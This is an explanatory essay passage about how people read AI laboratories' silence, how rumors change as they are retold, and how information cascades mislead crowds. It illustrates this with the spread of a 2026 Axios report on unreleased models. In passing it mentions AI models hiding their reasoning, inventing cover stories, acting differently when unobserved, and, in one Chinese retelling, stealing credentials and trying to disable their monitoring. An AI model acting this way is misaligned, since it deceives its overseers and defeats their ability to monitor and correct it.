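The observer starts with odds of 1 to 19, or 5 percent. The dismissal has a likelihood ratio of 2, which makes the odds 2 to 19, or 9.5 percent. The refusal has a ratio of 90 divided by 30, or 3, which makes them 6 to 19, or 24 percent. A breakthrough is now almost five times as probable as it was at the start, but it is still unlikely. An observer who concludes that there must be a breakthrough because the laboratory won't deny it is ignoring the 76 percent chance that there isn't one.

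If the laboratory never comments on anything, it refuses to answer in all 210 cases with a dismissal, so the likelihood ratio of its silence is 1 and the figure stays at 9.5 percent.

The result depends heavily on how often a laboratory with nothing to hide would refuse to answer. The example assumes 30 percent, which is probably too low for the dismissal of a chief executive, since lawyers would have reasons for caution whatever the cause. If the figure were 80 percent, the refusal would raise the probability of a breakthrough only from 9.5 to 10.6 percent. Silence can even be evidence against a breakthrough. Suppose that laboratories like to boast, so that those with a breakthrough stay silent 40 percent of the time and those without one 80 percent of the time. The ratio is then one half, and the refusal lowers the probability back to 5 percent. OpenAI's remarks to reporters in September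 2026 about the model it was training suggest that such boasting is a real possibility.

People can also easily count the same silence twice. In the example, the first step already takes into account that the laboratory gave no reason for the dismissal. Its refusal to answer reporters is new evidence only so far as a laboratory that had been quiet for ordinary reasons might have spoken when asked. A board that gives no reasons on Friday because it fears a lawsuit will probably give none on Monday either, so its second refusal should hardly change anyone's view.

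A forum post from the weekend after Altman's dismissal, *My current speculation as to what is happening at OpenAI*, offered three explanations for the board's silence: it could not share information about GPT-5, it faced some legal obstacle, or it was incompetent. The writer thought the legal explanation most likely and incompetence least likely. On those estimates the silence was poor evidence for a secret model, yet the writer also believed that a "GPT-5-like model" already existed and might be able to automate a tenth of the workforce. That belief rested partly on Altman's remarks about a recent advance. Sutskever later testified that the process was rushed and the board inexperienced, which is closest to the incompetence explanation.

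### Flyorov and the missing papers

The best-known correct inference from scientific silence is from the Second World War. Georgy Flyorov (also spelled Flerov) was a Soviet physicist who in 1940 had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split without an outside trigger. Soviet nuclear research stopped after the German invasion of June 1941, and Flyorov was sure it should resume. He noticed that American journals had stopped carrying new papers on nuclear physics and concluded that the Americans had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union start its own. The physicist Rudolf Peierls tells the story in his 1995 review of the historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, and says Flyorov was right.

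The inference worked because Western physicists had been publishing on nuclear questions so fast that their Soviet colleagues struggled to keep up. When they stopped, anyone with access to a library could notice. TIME reported during the war that The Physical Review, the leading American physics journal, had gone from two issues a month to one because so little new research was free of secrecy.

Even so, the evidence was weaker than it looks in hindsight. Most Soviet physicists had left nuclear research for other war work, and the Americans might have done the same. TIME also reported that other learned journals were getting thinner and that scientific bodies had announced voluntary censorship of all US scientific publications, so physics was not the only field publishing less. Flyorov could infer from the missing papers only that a project probably existed, not how far it had got. Enrico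 Fermi's team in Chicago did not start the first reactor until that December.

Historians are also unsure how much his deduction mattered. *Georgy Flerov*, a profile by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, describes it as unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. Soviet spies had already obtained better evidence. In the museum's 2018 *David Holloway's Interview*, Holloway says that a British government report on the feasibility of a bomb reached Moscow in October 1941. The secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trap, and nothing happened for months. Stalin signed an order for a research project on September 28, 1942, after further intelligence about German work, and made it a crash program only after Hiroshima.

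Publishing also carried risks for the Western scientists. Holloway describes how two Soviet physicists used a paper Peierls had published to calculate that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium. Peierls later wrote that he had wondered whether to publish it. Stopping publication revealed that there was something to protect, but when others already think a project is possible, that usually does less harm than revealing methods by continuing to publish.

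Observers of AI laboratories can seldom repeat Flyorov's reasoning, because the laboratories already keep most of their methods secret, and one more unpublished method is not a change. It would mean more if a laboratory stopped reporting something it had always reported.

### Altman's refusal to deny Q*

In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman comments on the no longer secret Q project*, The Decoder took Altman's "unfortunate leak" reply to The Verge as indirect confirmation of Q*, arguing that he could have denied the story if it had been made up.

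A commenter in a forum discussion of the rumor drew a more cautious conclusion from the same interview. Because Altman had avoided the question without denying that Q* existed, the commenter thought something roughly like it might exist. But neither the announcement of Altman's return nor Helen Toner's resignation statement mentioned Q*, so the commenter inferred that the project had played very little part in the firing. The later record supports both conclusions.

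The lack of a denial from Altman suggests the story was true only if he would probably have denied a false one. OpenAI had disputed the report about Murati's remarks to employees days earlier, which was some reason to think he would have. But his use of the word "leak" was stronger evidence than his refusal to comment, and outsiders would have learned much less without it.

Altman again refused to discuss Q* in a later interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, as Futurism's *Star F*ckers* reported. By then anyone would have expected him to refuse whether Q* was important or had come to nothing, so his refusal added almost no information.

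### The case for never commenting

If a laboratory refuses to comment on every rumor, including those it could easily and honestly deny, nobody can learn anything from a particular refusal. The laboratory also doesn't have to lie to protect a real secret, and its press office doesn't have to decide under pressure which rumors to answer.

*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) concerned a company that had falsely denied merger talks. In a footnote to the opinion, the US Supreme Court accepted that "no comment" may amount to an admission if companies truthfully deny merger rumors when there are no talks and decline to comment when there are. A laboratory's silence may likewise amount to an admission if the laboratory denies false rumors about its models and declines to comment on accurate ones.

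A policy of never commenting mostly harms laboratories with nothing to hide. In the invented example, 133 laboratories without a breakthrough could have lowered suspicion of themselves to 1.5 percent by denying the rumor, but under the policy they all stay at 9.5 percent. Average suspicion is the same either way. The policy spreads it evenly over all 210 cases, while selective denials would concentrate it on the 75 laboratories that refuse to answer.

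A fixed policy of silence is a good way to avoid alarming outsiders who need a lot of convincing, but a bad way to calm those who are already afraid. A rival that speeds up its own research when it thinks a breakthrough is at least 20 percent likely would do so in 75 of the 210 cases with selective denials, and in none with the fixed policy. A more nervous rival, one that acts at 5 percent, would speed up in 75 cases with selective denials and in all 210 with the fixed policy.

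A policy of never commenting is also hard to keep up. A laboratory facing a damaging false rumor will want to make an exception, and after one exception people will ask why it hasn't made another. This is unraveling again, because laboratories with nothing to hide speak first and leave the others exposed. Employees can weaken the policy too. If a chief executive hints at a discovery on stage, the laboratory has commented, whatever the press office says the next day.

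A narrower, more realistic rule would be for a laboratory to say in advance that it never discusses unreleased models, while still explaining its decisions about staff and management. Under this rule, OpenAI's board could still have given examples in 2023 of Altman's lack of candor, but it could not have ruled out a research result as the cause of his dismissal. Ruling one out would have created a problem later, because if another board dismissed an executive without doing the same, people would have tried to interpret its silence.

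## How a rumor forms and changes as it is retold

Most people compare their guesses about a laboratory's silence with others, unlike the observer in the earlier examples, who reasoned alone. An unconfirmed guess becomes a rumor once people pass it around. Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied why people share such guesses and how the story changes as it is retold.

### Importance times ambiguity

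The psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman began with the rumors that followed the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. People said that the US fleet was "wiped out" and that Washington did not dare admit it. In February 1942 Allport and Postman asked roughly 200 college students whether they thought the losses were greater than the official report stated, and 68 percent said yes. In a 1945 paper, which Schramm (1960) reprinted in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*, they explained that the attack mattered to nearly every citizen and that no one seemed sure how bad it had been.

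Their 1947 book, *The Psychology of Rumor*, turned this explanation into what they called the basic law of rumor:

R ~ i × a

Here R is the strength of the rumor, i is the importance of the subject to the people concerned, and a is the ambiguity of the evidence. Because the two factors multiply, a rumor needs both. Bus passengers care about the fare, but they don't trade rumors about it because it is posted by the door. They also don't trade rumors about what the driver ate for breakfast, because although they don't know, it doesn't matter to them.

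An official statement does not always remove ambiguity. The students had an official report, and most of them disbelieved it. Allport and Postman counted distrust as a source of ambiguity, along with missing or conflicting news. An AI laboratory can therefore publish a lot and still leave people guessing if they suspect it of withholding the important part.

Allport and Postman had little data to support the law, which they adapted from Douglas McGregor's 1938 work on how people make predictions rather than from measurements of rumors. Later researchers found importance hard to measure, and the Pearl Harbor survey provides no evidence that the factors multiply rather than add. The law is a reasonable summary of when rumors appear, but it is not suitable for calculations.

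### The retelling experiments

Allport and Postman had better evidence for how stories change. They showed an audience a slide of a busy scene, such as a battle or a subway car. Someone described about twenty details of the scene to a volunteer who could not see the screen. That volunteer told a second, who told a third, and so on through six or seven people. More than forty groups took part, including students, soldiers, hospital patients and police officials.

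The descriptions changed in three ways. Allport and Postman called the first leveling, in which the story loses detail and gets shorter. In the 11 experiments they used to measure it, about 70 percent of the details disappeared within five or six retellings, mostly early on. By then the story was short enough to repeat almost word for word.

Sharpening happens alongside leveling, as the few details that survive get more attention. Odd words survived, as did opening labels such as "This is a battle scene." Tellers also tended to move events into the present. Someone who hears that Mr. X paid $1.50 a pound for black-market chicken last week will often report that "they are charging" $1.50. Tellers added explanations too. One person who heard a garbled account of the subway scene decided there must have been an accident, and the people after him accepted this explanation.

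In assimilation, people change details to fit the story's theme or their own expectations. One picture in Allport and Postman's experiments showed a Red Cross truck carrying explosives, but people retelling the scene usually said it carried medical supplies. In more than half of the experiments with another picture, the retelling moved a razor from a white man's hand to a Black man's. Allport and Postman thought this might reflect a stereotype that people repeated without thinking, and not necessarily hatred.

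The two psychologists listed several ways their experiments differed from real rumors. The volunteers had been told to be accurate, had no stake in the story, and repeated it almost at once, which should have made their versions more faithful than real rumors. But they also could not ask questions, which probably made their versions less faithful. People without an audience gave about twice as many details.

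### Rumor as a group's attempt to work something out

In experiments on rumor, volunteers pass a correct description along a chain and distort it as they retell it. Outsiders had no correct description to start from when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani's 1966 theory fits such cases better than the experiments do. He called rumor "improvised news", which people produce together when they have no news or don't trust the news they have.

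*Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends* (DiFonzo and Bordia, 2007) builds on this view. People first try to understand a confusing situation alone, and when that fails they propose and discuss explanations with one another. Workers at a General Motors plant in Ypsilanti, Michigan, did this in the early 1990s, after the company announced that the plant would close but left most of their questions unanswered. Some said the plant would stay open to build the Saturn or the next Chevrolet Monte Carlo, and others said a Japanese company would take it over. In the week after the bombing of Hiroshima, people there discussed whether the Allies had sprayed the city with a fine gasoline mist. They also guessed, correctly, that the energy came from splitting small particles.

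On this view a rumor is a hypothesis, and passing it on is a way of asking whether anyone knows better. American Scientist's *Rumors Have Rules* adds that rumors can be especially valuable when officials have reason to hide something, as when an energy company withholds information about pollution. The same applies to AI laboratories, which have several reasons to hide things. But people can forget that a rumor began as a hypothesis, and then they distort it in the ways Allport and Postman observed.

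### Anxiety and belief

The psychologist Ralph Rosnow objected that the 1947 formula ignored emotion. In his revision, published in 1991 and again in 2001, he argued that people spread rumors to relieve anxiety as well as uncertainty, and that they prefer stories they find credible. Very anxious people are less careful about whether a story makes sense.

*Anxiety and Rumor* (Anthony, 1973) reports a small experiment in which anxious groups passed on rumors more than calm groups did. Anthony used a questionnaire to classify four groups of eight people as anxious or calm, then gave each group a rumor through one member chosen for his or her social ties. All four groups rated the topics about equally important, so importance does not explain the difference. With only 32 people, the experiment is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

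People pass on rumors they believe more readily than those they doubt, as DiFonzo notes in *Rumors*, an encyclopedia entry. Belief depends partly on how often they hear a story. One Wall Street stockbroker at first doubted a false rumor that the Clinton White House was covering up facts about an aide's death, but came to take it more seriously only because he kept hearing it. After a 1934 earthquake in India, however, people acted on rumors of further disaster that they did not believe. A rival laboratory might likewise prepare for a rumored breakthrough that it considers unlikely.

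### When workplace rumors become more accurate

DiFonzo reports that the rumors that have traveled furthest are often not the least reliable, so retelling does not always make a rumor less accurate. Rumors in an organization's established grapevine tend to be accurate, although rumors after natural disasters tend to be wrong.

Rumors seem to stay much more accurate when people can check them. In a field study from the Second World War, soldiers who could ask their officers about rumors passed on highly accurate ones. In a laboratory study, stories retold along a chain of people stayed more accurate when each listener could discuss the story with the teller. Rumors also become more accurate when people want to find out the truth, and less accurate when they want to please a friend or feel superior to another group. In one prison, rumors about who was informing on others circulated among inmates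 until the group reached a consensus, which everyone then had to go along with.

These findings suggest that a rumor about an unreleased model could be fairly accurate among a laboratory's engineers, who can ask the person who ran the test. It should become less reliable once it reaches people who can discuss it but have nobody to ask.

### The Axios report of November 24, 2026

Readers can follow this process closely in the case of a report that the news site Axios published early on November 24, 2026, because the original and many of the retellings are in writing. Mills (2026) wrote in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that the companies' internal models were becoming so powerful that "many employees no longer believe they can be safely released". The article cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, some of them outside the companies.

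Mills made claims about what employees think and about what the models do. Interviews are good evidence of what some employees think, though "many" is imprecise. They are weaker evidence of what the models do, because readers cannot see the tests or tell which sources had seen them.

The article contained several qualifications. Some insiders thought the problem of controlling the models was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. The models had not yet surpassed human intellect in virtually every field. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that Anthropic might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

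The headline left out some of this caution and described the models as "too powerful to ever release". Silverman found in *Lies, Damn Lies, Viral Content* that many news organizations put headlines declaring a rumor true above articles that treat it as unverified, and this is a mild case of that practice.

### What happened to the story over the next two days

Other writers took up the report within hours. The political site Raw Story published *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified* (2026), whose text was much calmer than its lurid headline. The psychologist Gary Marcus had mocked the excitement over Q* in 2023, but he took this report seriously and called the situation a crisis in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (2026). The celebrity news site TMZ published *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026). The technology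 sites Tom's Hardware and Gizmodo followed that day with *Frontier AI employees alarmed* (Morales, 2026) and *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026).

The story was on Chinese portals the next morning, Beijing time. iFeng's *突发！证明黎曼猜想之后，Anthropic未发布AI模型强到令人恐惧* (2026) called Anthropic's unreleased model frighteningly strong in its title. Sina's short item that afternoon, *AI模型强到厂商不敢发布 AI巨头内部安全争议升温* (2026), was more careful, although its title turned employees' doubts into a claim that companies "dare not" release their models. A day later, a longer article from Huxiu, *AI“奥本海默”时刻* (2026), announced AI's "Oppenheimer moment".

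| In the Axios article | In a retelling | Change |
|---|---|---|
| More than two dozen sources, some outside the companies | Marcus: "dozens of employees" are "freaking out" | Sources became employees, and concern became panic |
| Models are "difficult, if not impossible" to control in internal tests | iFeng: they are completely beyond human control | Strengthened |
| If future models are smarter than people, they will be able to trick them | Morales, in the preview text: "these could trick human testers" | A condition disappeared, and the future became the present |
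| Models have not yet surpassed people in virtually every field | Wright: some researchers say "a critical threshold has been crossed" | Apparently reversed, unless they meant another threshold |
| Some insiders think control is fixable | Wright: some think humanity will always be able to outsmart AI | Exaggerated |
| The same view, and both companies' replies | iFeng leaves them out | Dropped |
| Employees find executives out of touch with the risks | TMZ repeats this, then concludes that "industry leaders are seriously concerned" | Contradicted |
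| No such incident in the account of the tests | Huxiu: an unreleased Anthropic model stole credentials and tried to shut down its monitoring | Added |

Much of this resembles the old experiments. The word "ever" was at the top of the original page, where people notice and remember it, and a day later it survived in Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026). Morales' preview text moved a possible future into the present, as tellers did with the price of chicken. Writers also fitted the story to others that readers already knew. Morales' page asked whether this was the beginning of Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, and iFeng brought in *The Matrix* and Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice.

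Politicians also simplified the claim. Raw Story quoted Representative Greg Casar, who wrote that "employees at the AI labs" say they are building models too powerful to be safe. He left out the word "many" and did not mention any disagreement. Senator Brian Schatz called the alarm "nearly universal". He may have meant alarm about AI in general, but a reader who saw the remark next to the Axios story could easily think he was describing the labs' staff.

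The Chinese articles depart in one respect from the theory of Allport and Postman, who denied that rumors grow like snowballs. The longer Chinese versions did grow. The writers had the original at hand and did not have to rely on memory, so they had room to add things. iFeng added a claim by a blogger named only as Chris that Anthropic had two new models, that one called "Model 5" was performing very well, and that a leap far larger than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was coming. iFeng insisted that this was not speculation and cited the Axios report as support. But Mills had reported only that stronger unreleased models existed, which is no evidence for the blogger's details.

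The same article turned a commentator's remark about people he knew into an unsourced claim about the whole industry. Andrew Curran had written that many laboratory insiders he knew had gone quiet since June. iFeng credited him near the top, but further down it stated as fact that panic had begun to spread inside the laboratories in June and that almost all developers had been extremely optimistic before then.

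Huxiu's story about the stolen credentials is harder to judge. It may come from a published safety document or from other reporting, but Huxiu credits it to Anthropic insiders, so a reader would assume that Axios' sources had described it. Another of Huxiu's additions makes one claim easier to check. Mills' sources said that advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for it, and Huxiu added a figure from the system card, or safety report, for OpenAI's released model GPT-6 Astra. The model could control its written reasoning as instructed in 60.9 percent of tests, compared with 16.1 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes the sources' concern more plausible, though it does not prove that unreleased models deceive anyone.

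Several retellings kept important qualifications. Sina kept "many employees", Wright reported that the insiders disagreed, and Huxiu included both companies' replies. Most of these writers also seem to have worked directly from the Axios article, so a single rewrite was enough to produce the changes in the table. Readers could correct most of the distortions by opening the original, which nobody in Allport and Postman's chain could do, but they still could not inspect the models.

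### Whether such reports are marketing

Sina reported that some members of the public saw the talk of dangerous models as self-praise by AI companies. Others had made the accusation before. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta,* (Bordoloi, 2026), a tongue-in-cheek column published that September, connected stories of rogue AI agents with the industry's "IPO season". Calling a model too powerful to release makes it sound valuable, and the timing of the Axios report fits this reading, since Anthropic's shares had started trading five days earlier.

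A company trying to impress new shareholders would be unlikely to plant this story. Employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models. Mills also wrote that the problem could significantly slow the AI boom. Some individual sources may still have enjoyed describing how powerful their work was. Marcus was probably about right in allowing that "some of this may be PR" while finding much of the fear genuine.

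The claims could be true even if the motive for making them was marketing. Four days before the report, an Anthropic mathematician had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with an unreleased version of Claude. Readers therefore had good evidence that at least one company had a very capable model in-house, but much less evidence about whether anyone could control it.

### Anonymous accounts and vague posts

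Reporters leave some ambiguity in their stories on purpose. A source who may lose a job needs anonymity, and the reporter must often also hide the source's role and which tests the source saw. Readers need those facts to judge the claim, so protecting the source almost always makes it easier for the rumor to grow.

Employees create a different kind of ambiguity when they post hints of something important without saying what it is. Hieu Pham's remark in February 2026 about "finally" feeling an existential threat from AI is one example, whatever he intended. An employee might write such a post to warn people without breaking a confidentiality agreement, to get attention, or to make the company look exciting. The employee risks little, because a post that makes no definite claim cannot turn out to be wrong. Readers have to guess what the post means, and anxious readers tend to guess something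 frightening. Wright described most of the warnings that AI researchers published in September 2026 as "pretty vague", though they generally involved a superintelligence escaping human control.

A rumor can start without anyone intending to hint at anything. At the start of November 2026, someone found the name "Claude Mythos 5.5" in the source code of Anthropic's website, and a developer posted 3D work that Claude Fable 5.5 had supposedly made. Sina's *一夜之间，GPT-6.2 Astra 和 Fable 5.5 双双曝光，AI 圈疯狂 11 月要来了* (2026) presented these findings as the exposure of new models and predicted a crazy November for AI. A name in a website's code may refer to a finished model, a placeholder, or a plan that the company later drops.

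Employees can give a specific warning without revealing a secret. In September 2026 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote that models were becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they believe nobody is watching or controlling them, according to Wright. Selsam predicted that models would increasingly seem aligned, or appear to act as people intend, even when they were not. Other researchers can dispute that claim or design a test for it without guessing what Selsam had seen.

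## How a rumor spreads and why agreement can mislead

When thousands of people repeat the same story about an AI laboratory, their agreement is a strong reason to believe it if each of them had separate evidence. But if most of them copied the first few, the story has little more support than the opinions of those few.

### How sensible people can copy a mistake

Two 1992 papers showed that a crowd can reach a wrong answer by copying, even when everyone in it reasons perfectly. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of two neighboring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51 percent chance of being the better one. Each of 100 diners also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the tips favor B, but the diner whose tip favors A happens to arrive first and goes to A.

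The second diner can tell from this choice that the first had a tip for A. That tip cancels her own tip for B, so she falls back on the 51 percent chance that A is better and picks A too. She would have picked A whichever tip she had, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position as she was. All 100 end up at A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

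*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gave information cascades their name. It defines a cascade as a state in which people do best to copy those ahead of them, whatever their own information suggests. Its model can also be used to calculate how often the crowd goes wrong.

Suppose there is a rumor that a laboratory has a hidden breakthrough, and the rumor is equally likely to be true or false. Observers announce one after another whether they believe it. Each has a private clue that is right 70 percent of the time and hears the earlier announcements but not the clues behind them. Suppose also that the rumor is in fact false.

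The first observer has only one clue and announces what it suggests. The second can infer that clue from the announcement and also has a clue of their own. If the two clues match, the second observer makes the same announcement. If they conflict, they cancel out, and the second observer flips a coin to decide what to announce.

If the first two observers disagreed, their clues cancel, and the third relies on their own clue. If both announced a breakthrough, the third should join them even with a clue that points the other way. The first two both announce a breakthrough 59.5 percent of the time when there is one and 19.5 percent of the time when there isn't, which is a likelihood ratio of about 3. One contrary clue has a ratio of only 70 to 30, or about 2.3, in the other direction. The third observer should therefore still think a breakthrough 57 percent likely, and announces one. The fourth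 knows that the third would have done this whatever their own clue, so the fourth learns nothing from it and also announces a breakthrough regardless of their own clue, which starts a cascade.

The first two observers can both be wrong in two ways. Both clues may be wrong, which happens 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). Or the first clue may be wrong and the second right, with the coin then landing on the wrong side, which happens 10.5 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5). Together that makes 19.5 percent. Both observers are right 59.5 percent of the time, and in the remaining 21 percent they disagree and the next pair starts over with the same chances. The share of cascades that are wrong is therefore 19.5 divided by 79, or 24.7 percent. For clues that are right with probability p, the general formula is

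P(wrong cascade) = (1 − p)(2 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)].

The crowd is wrong about a quarter of the time, hardly better than the 30 percent error rate of one person working alone. If 21 observers had voted in secret on their own clues, the majority would have been wrong less than 3 percent of the time. Cascades also start so fast that after ten people have spoken, the chance that none has begun is about 0.04 percent.

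A crowd's agreement can be even less informative if one person seems to know slightly more than the rest. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that when the person with the best clue speaks first, the second copies at once, and the group's agreement reflects only that clue. Rumors about AI often pass early through someone who has a large following and seems to have inside knowledge. When Elon Musk posted to ask what had scared Ilya Sutskever, readers could reasonably assume that a co-founder of OpenAI knew more than they did, although he was asking the same question.

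### Why a cascade breaks easily

People who join a cascade later add no evidence, so a cascade of a million people is based on no more evidence than a cascade of three. New evidence only has to outweigh the first two announcements.

Suppose the crowd wrongly believes in the breakthrough, and everyone then learns a fact that is twice as likely if there is no breakthrough. This fact is weaker evidence than one private clue, but it cuts the odds of a breakthrough from about 3 to 1 to about 1.5 to 1. Anyone whose own clue contradicts the rumor should now speak against it, and those who come later can again learn from other people's clues. A fact about seven times as likely if there is no breakthrough would make everyone reject the rumor at once, including people whose own clue supports it. The sworn testimony about Sam Altman's dismissal may have been that strong, but the earliest testimony came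 nearly two years after the rumor.

A few public facts can make a large difference in the long run. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that when clues are right 75 percent of the time, the thousandth person has an 81 percent chance of being in a correct cascade. That chance rises to 86 percent if, on average, one extra clue becomes public for every thousand people, and to 98 percent if ten do.

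Weak public evidence can do harm if it appears before anyone has spoken. People may rely on it so much that what they say reveals less of what they know privately, which can leave those who come later worse off. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention early, sketchy reports on the benefits of oat bran, which set off a fad. An ambiguous post by a laboratory employee could have the same effect on a discussion that has barely started.

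### What people do in experiments

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published the classic laboratory test in 1997. The experimenters secretly chose one of two urns, one with two light balls and one dark ball, the other with two dark and one light. Six participants took turns drawing a ball in private, putting it back, and announcing which urn they thought it came from. They earned money for a correct answer. In 56 rounds of the basic version, the early announcements leaned far enough toward one urn that later participants should have ignored their own draw. Cascades formed in 41 of those rounds.

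Later work suggested that people copy less than they should. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 such experiments and found that when participants would have done best to follow others against their own clue, they usually didn't. In these situations, according to Weizsäcker's 2008 working paper, they earned 53 percent of what they could have, only slightly more than by choosing at random. The average participant gave up a private clue only when the odds that it was wrong were better than 2 to 1, although anything above even odds should have been enough.

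That figure is probably too harsh. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment with the same title, noted that Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the clues from the data instead of using the true values set by the experimenters. They recalculated with the true values and a slightly different collection of 30,683 decisions. By their analysis, in situations where people should have followed others, they did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent in Weizsäcker's analysis, and earned 87 percent of what the best choice would have paid. People do favor their own evidence, but only moderately. This costs them some money but helps everyone who decides after them, because their announcements still contain information.

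People with good evidence can abandon it when they face a large majority. *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory* (March and Ziegelmeyer, 2018) describes an experiment in which some participants had private clues that were right 86 percent of the time and saw guesses by people whose clues were right only 67 percent of the time. A run of identical guesses contained at most as much information as two of those weaker clues, so the better-informed participants should always have trusted their own. Yet when the guesses against their clue outnumbered those for it by four or more, the average better-informed participant followed the majority. These participants would have earned more if they had never seen anyone else's guesses.

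Changing a real crowd's mind may therefore be harder than the 1992 theory implies. An engineer with good technical reasons to doubt a popular rumor should, in theory, break the cascade, but may defer to the crowd instead.

None of these experiments was about AI, and the participants had advantages over people who discuss a laboratory online. They all had a private clue, knew how reliable it was, and earned money for being right. Most people who repeat a rumor about an unreleased model have no private clue, so they aren't ignoring one when they copy others, but their agreement likewise adds no evidence that the rumor is true.

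The model also assumes that people see what others decided but not why. If they could see the earlier clues, enough contrary evidence would eventually reverse the crowd's decision. People often give reasons when they argue about AI online, and a forecaster who puts the chance of a breakthrough at 15 percent reveals more than one who only says "I don't believe it". Reposts and likes are much closer to the model's yes-or-no decisions, so cascades should be more of a problem there than among forecasters who publish numbers. This is a prediction from the theory, which the experiments described here did not test on AI rumors.

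### Rumors that spread like an infection

In cascade models, people weigh evidence before they go along with others, whereas in contagion models, hearing a claim is enough to make someone pass it on. Daley and Kendall (1964), in *Epidemics and Rumours*, warned that a rumor need not spread the way a disease does, because the result depends on why people stop spreading it.

In Daley and Kendall's model, people stop spreading a rumor when they find that others already know it. Maki and Thompson published a simpler version in 1973. One person knows a rumor and tells people chosen at random, one at a time. A listener who hasn't heard it starts spreading it too. If the listener already knows it, the teller stops for good. The rumor ends when nobody is still telling it. The versions differ when two spreaders meet. Both stop in Daley and Kendall's, but only the one who started the conversation stops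 in Maki and Thompson's.

In either version, about 20 percent of a large population never hears the rumor. For the simpler version, we can see why by counting the attempts to pass it on. Everyone who hears the rumor eventually makes one failed attempt, and everyone except the first person heard it through one successful attempt, so there are about two attempts for each person who hears. If 80 percent of people hear, that is 1.6 attempts per member of the population. The attempts reach people at random, so the chance that all of them miss a particular person is e^−1.6, or about 20 percent, which matches the 80 percent assumed.

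Duan and Ganesh (2020), in *The Proportion of the Population Never Hearing a Rumour*, let people keep going until they have failed k times. The share y who never hear is then the solution below 1 of

y = e^−(k+1)(1−y).

If people stop spreading the rumor after their second failure, 6 percent never hear it. If they stop after the third, only 2 percent never hear it, so a little extra persistence is enough to reach almost everyone.

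Lebensztayn and Rodriguez (2025), in *The maximum proportion of spreaders in stochastic rumor models*, calculated that in both classic models, about 31 percent of the population is spreading the rumor at the peak. They also note that rumor models have no threshold. A disease dies out if each patient infects fewer than one other person on average, but almost nobody has heard a new rumor, so the people telling it have little reason to stop.

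In the contagion models, a false claim spreads exactly as far as a true one. The models measure how many people have heard a claim, not how many believe it. If a rumor spreads purely by contagion, its popularity is therefore no evidence that it is true. In a cascade, popularity is at least weak evidence, because the first two people had clues that were more often right than wrong.

Rumors about AI laboratories probably fall somewhere between the two. People lose interest in a story once everyone they know has seen it. But the models assume that any two people are equally likely to talk, which fits AI rumors poorly because a single post, like Matt Shumer's in February 2026, can draw tens of millions of views. The 20 percent figure is therefore no guide to how many people missed a particular AI rumor.

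### Whether false news spreads further

The best-known measurements of real rumors come from Twitter. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) tracked about 126,000 stories that some 3 million people shared between 2006 and 2017. Fact-checking organizations had judged the stories true or false. The most widely spread 1 percent of false stories reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true ones rarely reached more than 1,000. People were also 70 percent more likely to retweet false stories than true ones, according to Mother Jones' *Twitter Users Spread Fake News Farther and Faster Than the Truth* (2018).

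Automated accounts did not explain the gap between false and true stories, because they spread both at the same rate. Vosoughi and colleagues found that false stories were more novel and drew replies with more fear, disgust and surprise, while replies to true stories expressed more anticipation, sadness, joy and trust. The gap was widest in politics. False political stories reached 20,000 people nearly three times faster than other false news reached 10,000.

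Vosoughi and colleagues also reported that false stories traveled through longer and broader chains of retweets, which might suggest that they spread differently. Large chains tend to be long and broad whether the story is true or false, so when Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalyzed the data in 2021, they compared true and false stories that had reached similar numbers of people. The differences in shape then largely disappeared. They concluded that the two kinds of news spread by similar mechanisms, "differing primarily in the basic infectiousness of their spreading process", as *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) quotes them.

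A difference in how likely people are to share two stories is enough to produce a large gap in how far they spread. Suppose each share of a true story leads on average to 0.5 more shares. One post then produces 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, or 2 shares in all, counting the original post. If people are 70 percent more likely to pass on a false story, each share leads to 0.85 more, and the total is almost 7.

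It is less clear why false news is more infectious. *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* argues that people share news for the same social reasons that they gossip, and that they may share a false story because something about it is striking, whether or not they believe it. If that is right, the number of shares is a poor measure of how many people are convinced.

Wide sharing alone doesn't show that an AI rumor is probably false. Rumors of hidden breakthroughs are novel and often frightening, like the false stories on Twitter, but so is some accurate AI news, such as Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that Claude Mythos was too risky for general release. The Twitter data also end five years before ChatGPT appeared and include only stories that fact-checkers could settle, whereas nobody could have settled the Q* rumor in the week it spread.

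### Counting the same report twice

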